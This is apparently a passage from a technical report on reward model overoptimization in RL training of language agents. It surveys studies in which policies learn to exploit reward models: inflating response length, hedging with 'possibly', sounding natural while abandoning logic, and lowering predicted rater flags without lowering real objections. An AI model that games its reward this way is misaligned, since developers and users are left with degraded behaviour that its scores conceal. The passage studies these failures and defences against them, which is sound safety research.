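Aouad and colleagues asked how much further a developer can safely optimize against a reward model trained on more data. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, almost the same as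 a plain logarithm (99.0%) and far more than a straight line (57.1%). The pattern held when they drew the labels at random from preference probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels.

Collecting more comparisons brings steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the true reward by about 12%. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. However, it assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover votes collected during training. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, without training a policy.

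*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning. Its proxy reward targeted surface features of the answers, and over about 15,000 reward calls it rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A reward model trained on votes should do better than such a crude proxy.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied more realistic rewards by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and the model being trained also served as the prompted grader. Training on the grader's scores raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. At its best, training achieved 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. The grader's scores became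 less correlated with the expert's as training went on.

None of these experiments measured calibration to a divided panel of raters, but they make it likely that training an agent on predicted flag fractions would eventually lower the predictions without lowering the actual share of raters who object.

### Actions the raters never saw

Calibration can also fail when an agent changes how often it takes familiar kinds of action. Suppose a reward model predicts a flag fraction of 0.20 for both single-file edits and scripts that change several files at once, but raters flag 5% of the edits and 35% of the scripts. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.20.

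Suppose the scripts finish more work. They earn a higher task reward for the same predicted penalty, so training shifts the agent toward them. Once scripts make up 90% of these actions, raters flag 32% of them on average. The reward model is no longer calibrated, even though neither it nor the raters have changed.

The agent may also find actions that the raters never judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Test accuracy can be a poor guide to what happens then. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an empathetic chatbot with two kinds of reward model. WorldPM, which outputs a single score, reached 98.0% accuracy on familiar test data and 78.3% on unfamiliar data. A judge that writes out its reasoning reached 93.3% and 69.0%, but its test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

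WorldPM did much worse as a training reward than the reasoning judge, which produced steady improvement under the same training settings. With WorldPM, the chatbot's responses grew until they hit the length limit within a few steps. The preferred answers in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to favor length itself.

A second pair of judges, trained to tell human writing from machine writing, had the same problem. The judge given only the reply scored 90.8% on the test set, slightly above the 89.5% of the judge also given the conversation. But training against the reply-only judge taught the chatbot to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. A scope reward model given a command without the user's full request would probably be easy to exploit in a similar way.

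### When the raters or the product change

A flag fraction describes one panel with one set of instructions. The same action may get a different fraction if the developer hires stricter raters, if the product gains an undo button, or if users get used to agents taking more initiative. There seems to be no published measurement of how much any of these changes shifts flag fractions.

Some changes would be easy to correct for. If a new panel is stricter about everything, adding a constant such as 0.81 to every logit might be enough. That would raise a prediction of 0.40 to 0.60 and one of 0.05 to 0.11. But if the developer adds a rule about shared files, only predictions about shared files become wrong, and a uniform shift would make the others wrong too.

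### How group normalization magnifies small errors

GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward and often divides by its standard deviation. Consider two groups of four attempts:

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Scores after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.014 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Group 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.354 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

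Both groups produce equally large policy updates. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the update insensitive to any shift or rescaling of the rewards. In Group 1, the four attempts might be versions of Action A with equal task rewards, a true flag fraction of 0.40 and predictions between 0.38 and 0.42. The policy would then get a full-sized update based entirely on prediction error.

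The effect of prediction errors probably gets worse as training continues. Early on, the true rewards of the attempts in a group might have a standard deviation of 0.2. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, they account for 6% of the variance in the rewards. Later, when the attempts are more alike and the standard deviation of their true rewards is only 0.02, the same errors account for 86%. Normalization gives both groups updates of the same overall size.

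*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on training research agents over more than 75 turns of tool use, skips the division. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the others, so two attempts whose rewards differ by 0.02 score 0.02 and −0.02. In the groups above, this gives the best attempt in Group 1 a score of 0.027 and the best in Group 2 a score of 0.667, which is 25 times as large. Groups whose attempts really differ then affect training more than groups whose rewards differ only by error. Repeatable errors would still push the policy in the wrong direction, but more slowly. The paper's main experiments test other parts of its method, so they do not show how much skipping the division helps.

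### Merging rewards that are nearly equal

Another approach is to remove small differences in reward before training uses them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different rewards to equally good responses. In one example, the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8.

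They measure two properties, treating reward gaps no larger than a tolerance ε as ties:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when response a is better than response b.
- **Specificity** is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by at most ε when the two responses are equally good.

A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels one reward unit apart, and the reward adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The error never reverses the order of responses from different levels, but two responses at the same level almost never get the same reward. Treating rewards within ε of each other as tied helps only partly. For neighboring levels, discriminative ability (the share of unequal pairs told apart) is 1 − ε²/2, and specificity (the share of equal pairs treated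 as tied) is ε(2 − ε), so their average never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two levels, a single cutoff halfway between them makes both measures equal to 1.

In practice nobody knows where the cutoffs belong, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and use the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. They use this to calculate the probability that two responses' rewards are within a chosen distance of each other, then cluster the responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a cluster. Each cluster's reward is its rank (1, 2, 3 and so on). This method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it made policy training take about 15% longer.

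They first tested the method on questions with several correct answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

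Clustering raised specificity for all four models, but it sometimes merged right answers with wrong ones. The share of questions on which every right answer outscored every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

One controlled experiment used reward models with a deliberate flaw. They were trained on preferences of which 80% or 90% favored following instructions correctly and the rest favored hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw rewards first got better at the task and then worse. With the 80% mixture, they also hedged more and more. On a riddle that the model answered with "a casino", the policy trained on raw rewards was adding "possibly" to most of its sentences by step 112, while the one trained on clustered rewards had given the same fairly direct answer since step 64. Clipping extreme rewards, a simpler fix than clustering,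 worked well with the 90% mixture and failed badly with the 80% one.

The last experiment used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts, with two strengths of KL regularization and three runs per setting. Across three benchmarks, clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as ties. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 47.2% on it before this training.

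| Reward model | Raw, weak KL | Clustered, weak KL | Raw, strong KL | Clustered, strong KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most where the raw reward had damaged the model. The drop from 51.6% to 33.4% does not count as significant because one of the three clustered runs failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. With so few runs, "never significantly worse" is a weak guarantee.

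### Whether to discretize flag fractions

Two other results seem to disagree about discrete rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried both continuous and discrete rewards with WorldPM. The continuous reward was the estimated probability that the chatbot's response was better than a reference answer, and the discrete one was a yes-or-no verdict. The discrete reward delayed the runaway growth in scores, though they show this only in a graph.

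Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that discretizing a reward can make the trained model perform worse. They trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs, using either the overlap with the correct box as the reward or a yes-or-no version that counted any overlap above a threshold as a success. The table shows the share of images on which each trained model exceeded a given overlap.

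| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous overlap | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |
| Success above 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Success above 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The likely explanation is that the overlap was an exact measurement, so every difference in reward was real, whereas WorldPM's scores were estimates, and many of the differences between them were errors. A developer should therefore keep differences in predicted flag fractions that are large compared with the prediction error and treat small ones as ties. With an error of 0.1, the developer should keep the gap between Action A (0.40) and Action B (0.05) but treat 0.38 and 0.42 as equal.

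Viswanathan and colleagues regard preferences between equally useful responses as artifacts of context, interpretation or bias. That assumption does not entirely suit scope judgments, because a split vote is the information the developer wants flag fractions to preserve. Clustering makes sense here only for handling the reward model's uncertainty, and a divided vote should not be a reason to merge actions.

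Ranks are also a poor scope penalty. Predictions of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.95 would become three evenly spaced ranks, and the gap between the highest and lowest rank would depend on how many clusters the group contained. The same penalty weight would therefore have a different effect on each task. Replacing each rank with the cluster's average predicted fraction would solve this, but nobody appears to have tested it.

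Fixed bands are simpler, but they have to be wide. Suppose the error is 0.1 and two actions have the same true fraction, which is in the middle of a band. If the bands are 0.2 wide, the two predictions land in different bands 48% of the time. If the bands are 0.4 wide, this falls to 9%. For actions near the edge of a band, the predictions still land in different bands about half the time.

Grouping predictions into bands would reduce the selection problem but not remove it. Suppose predictions from 0.2 to 0.6 all count as 0.4, and lower ones count as 0.1. With 16 versions of Action A, there is a 31% chance that at least one falls into the lower band and gains 0.3. The average unearned advantage drops from 0.18 to about 0.09. However, the agent would get no credit for finding a way to do the same work with only 25% of raters flagging it.

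All of this requires a fairly accurate reward model, but the best vote-predicting judge described earlier was typically off by 0.28, which is more than a quarter of the range from 0 to 1.

### Fresh votes and recalibration

The most direct remedy is to pause training from time to time, collect votes on the agent's current actions and update the reward model. In Ye and Benton's experiments, how well this worked depended on what the raters provided. For stories, they gave one reward model 20,000 of the expert's written evaluations at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 training steps, and it achieved all of the possible improvement. Another reward model got the same amount of data but only the numerical scores. Each update brought it back in line with the expert, but the policy overoptimized against it again within 200 steps.

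A model that predicts only the fraction of raters who flag an action resembles the scores-only version, so fresh votes alone may not keep it calibrated for long. Asking raters for a short written reason might help, and would also help the developer separate mistakes and unclear rules from differences in values. These results come from one or two runs per method with a language model as the expert, so reasons written by humans may be less useful.

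The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each time. It also cites work in which reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation data but often lost that advantage when a policy trained against them.

Ye and Benton found overoptimization hard to reverse, so a developer should save earlier versions of the agent and check often. In the experiments that updated the grader's prompt, they used 100 expert evaluations per check and trained for 50 steps between checks. Choosing outputs on which the grader disagreed with the expert or was inconsistent with itself worked no better than choosing at random. A random sample is better for checking calibration, because a sample of suspected errors would make the model look worse than it is.

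Such checks require fairly few ratings for flag fractions. Suppose the reward model's average prediction for 500 randomly chosen actions is 0.10, and one rater judges each action. If the raters flag 18%, the standard error is about 0.02, so sampling error clearly doesn't explain the gap of 0.08.

The developer could then recalibrate the predictions without retraining the whole model, but this would correct only the average across actions with the same prediction. In the example with scripts, fresh votes would show that actions predicted at 0.20 now have a flag rate of 0.32, so all of these predictions would be raised to 0.32. But raters flag only 5% of the single-file edits, so their penalty, already too high, would rise further, and the agent would still have no reason to prefer them to scripts. Fixing that requires a reward model that predicts different flag rates for the two.

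Group normalization can also cancel a recalibration. If the attempts in a group differ only in their predicted fractions, shifting or rescaling all the predictions leaves the update unchanged.

### Held-out raters

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments and calibration checks. For flag fractions, it is best to hold out raters as well as actions. New votes from the raters who supplied the training data can show whether the model memorized its examples, but detecting that those raters are unusually strict or lenient requires votes from other people.

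Different samples can help the developer find out why the predictions have gone wrong:

| Actions to rate again | What an unexpected result suggests |
|---|---|
| Old training actions, with new raters | If the flag fractions have changed, so have the raters' standards or the product |
| A random sample of the agent's current actions | If the predictions are too low here but not for the old actions, the agent has moved to actions the model misjudges |
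| The highest-scoring attempt in each group | If the predictions are too low only here, selection is the likely cause |

Held-out votes lose some of their value if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose 16 versions are equally good and each measured flag rate has a standard error of 0.02. The version that looks best will appear about 0.035 better than it is, for the same reason that the lowest of 16 predictions is too low. The developer should therefore reserve one group of raters and use their votes only to evaluate the version it has chosen.
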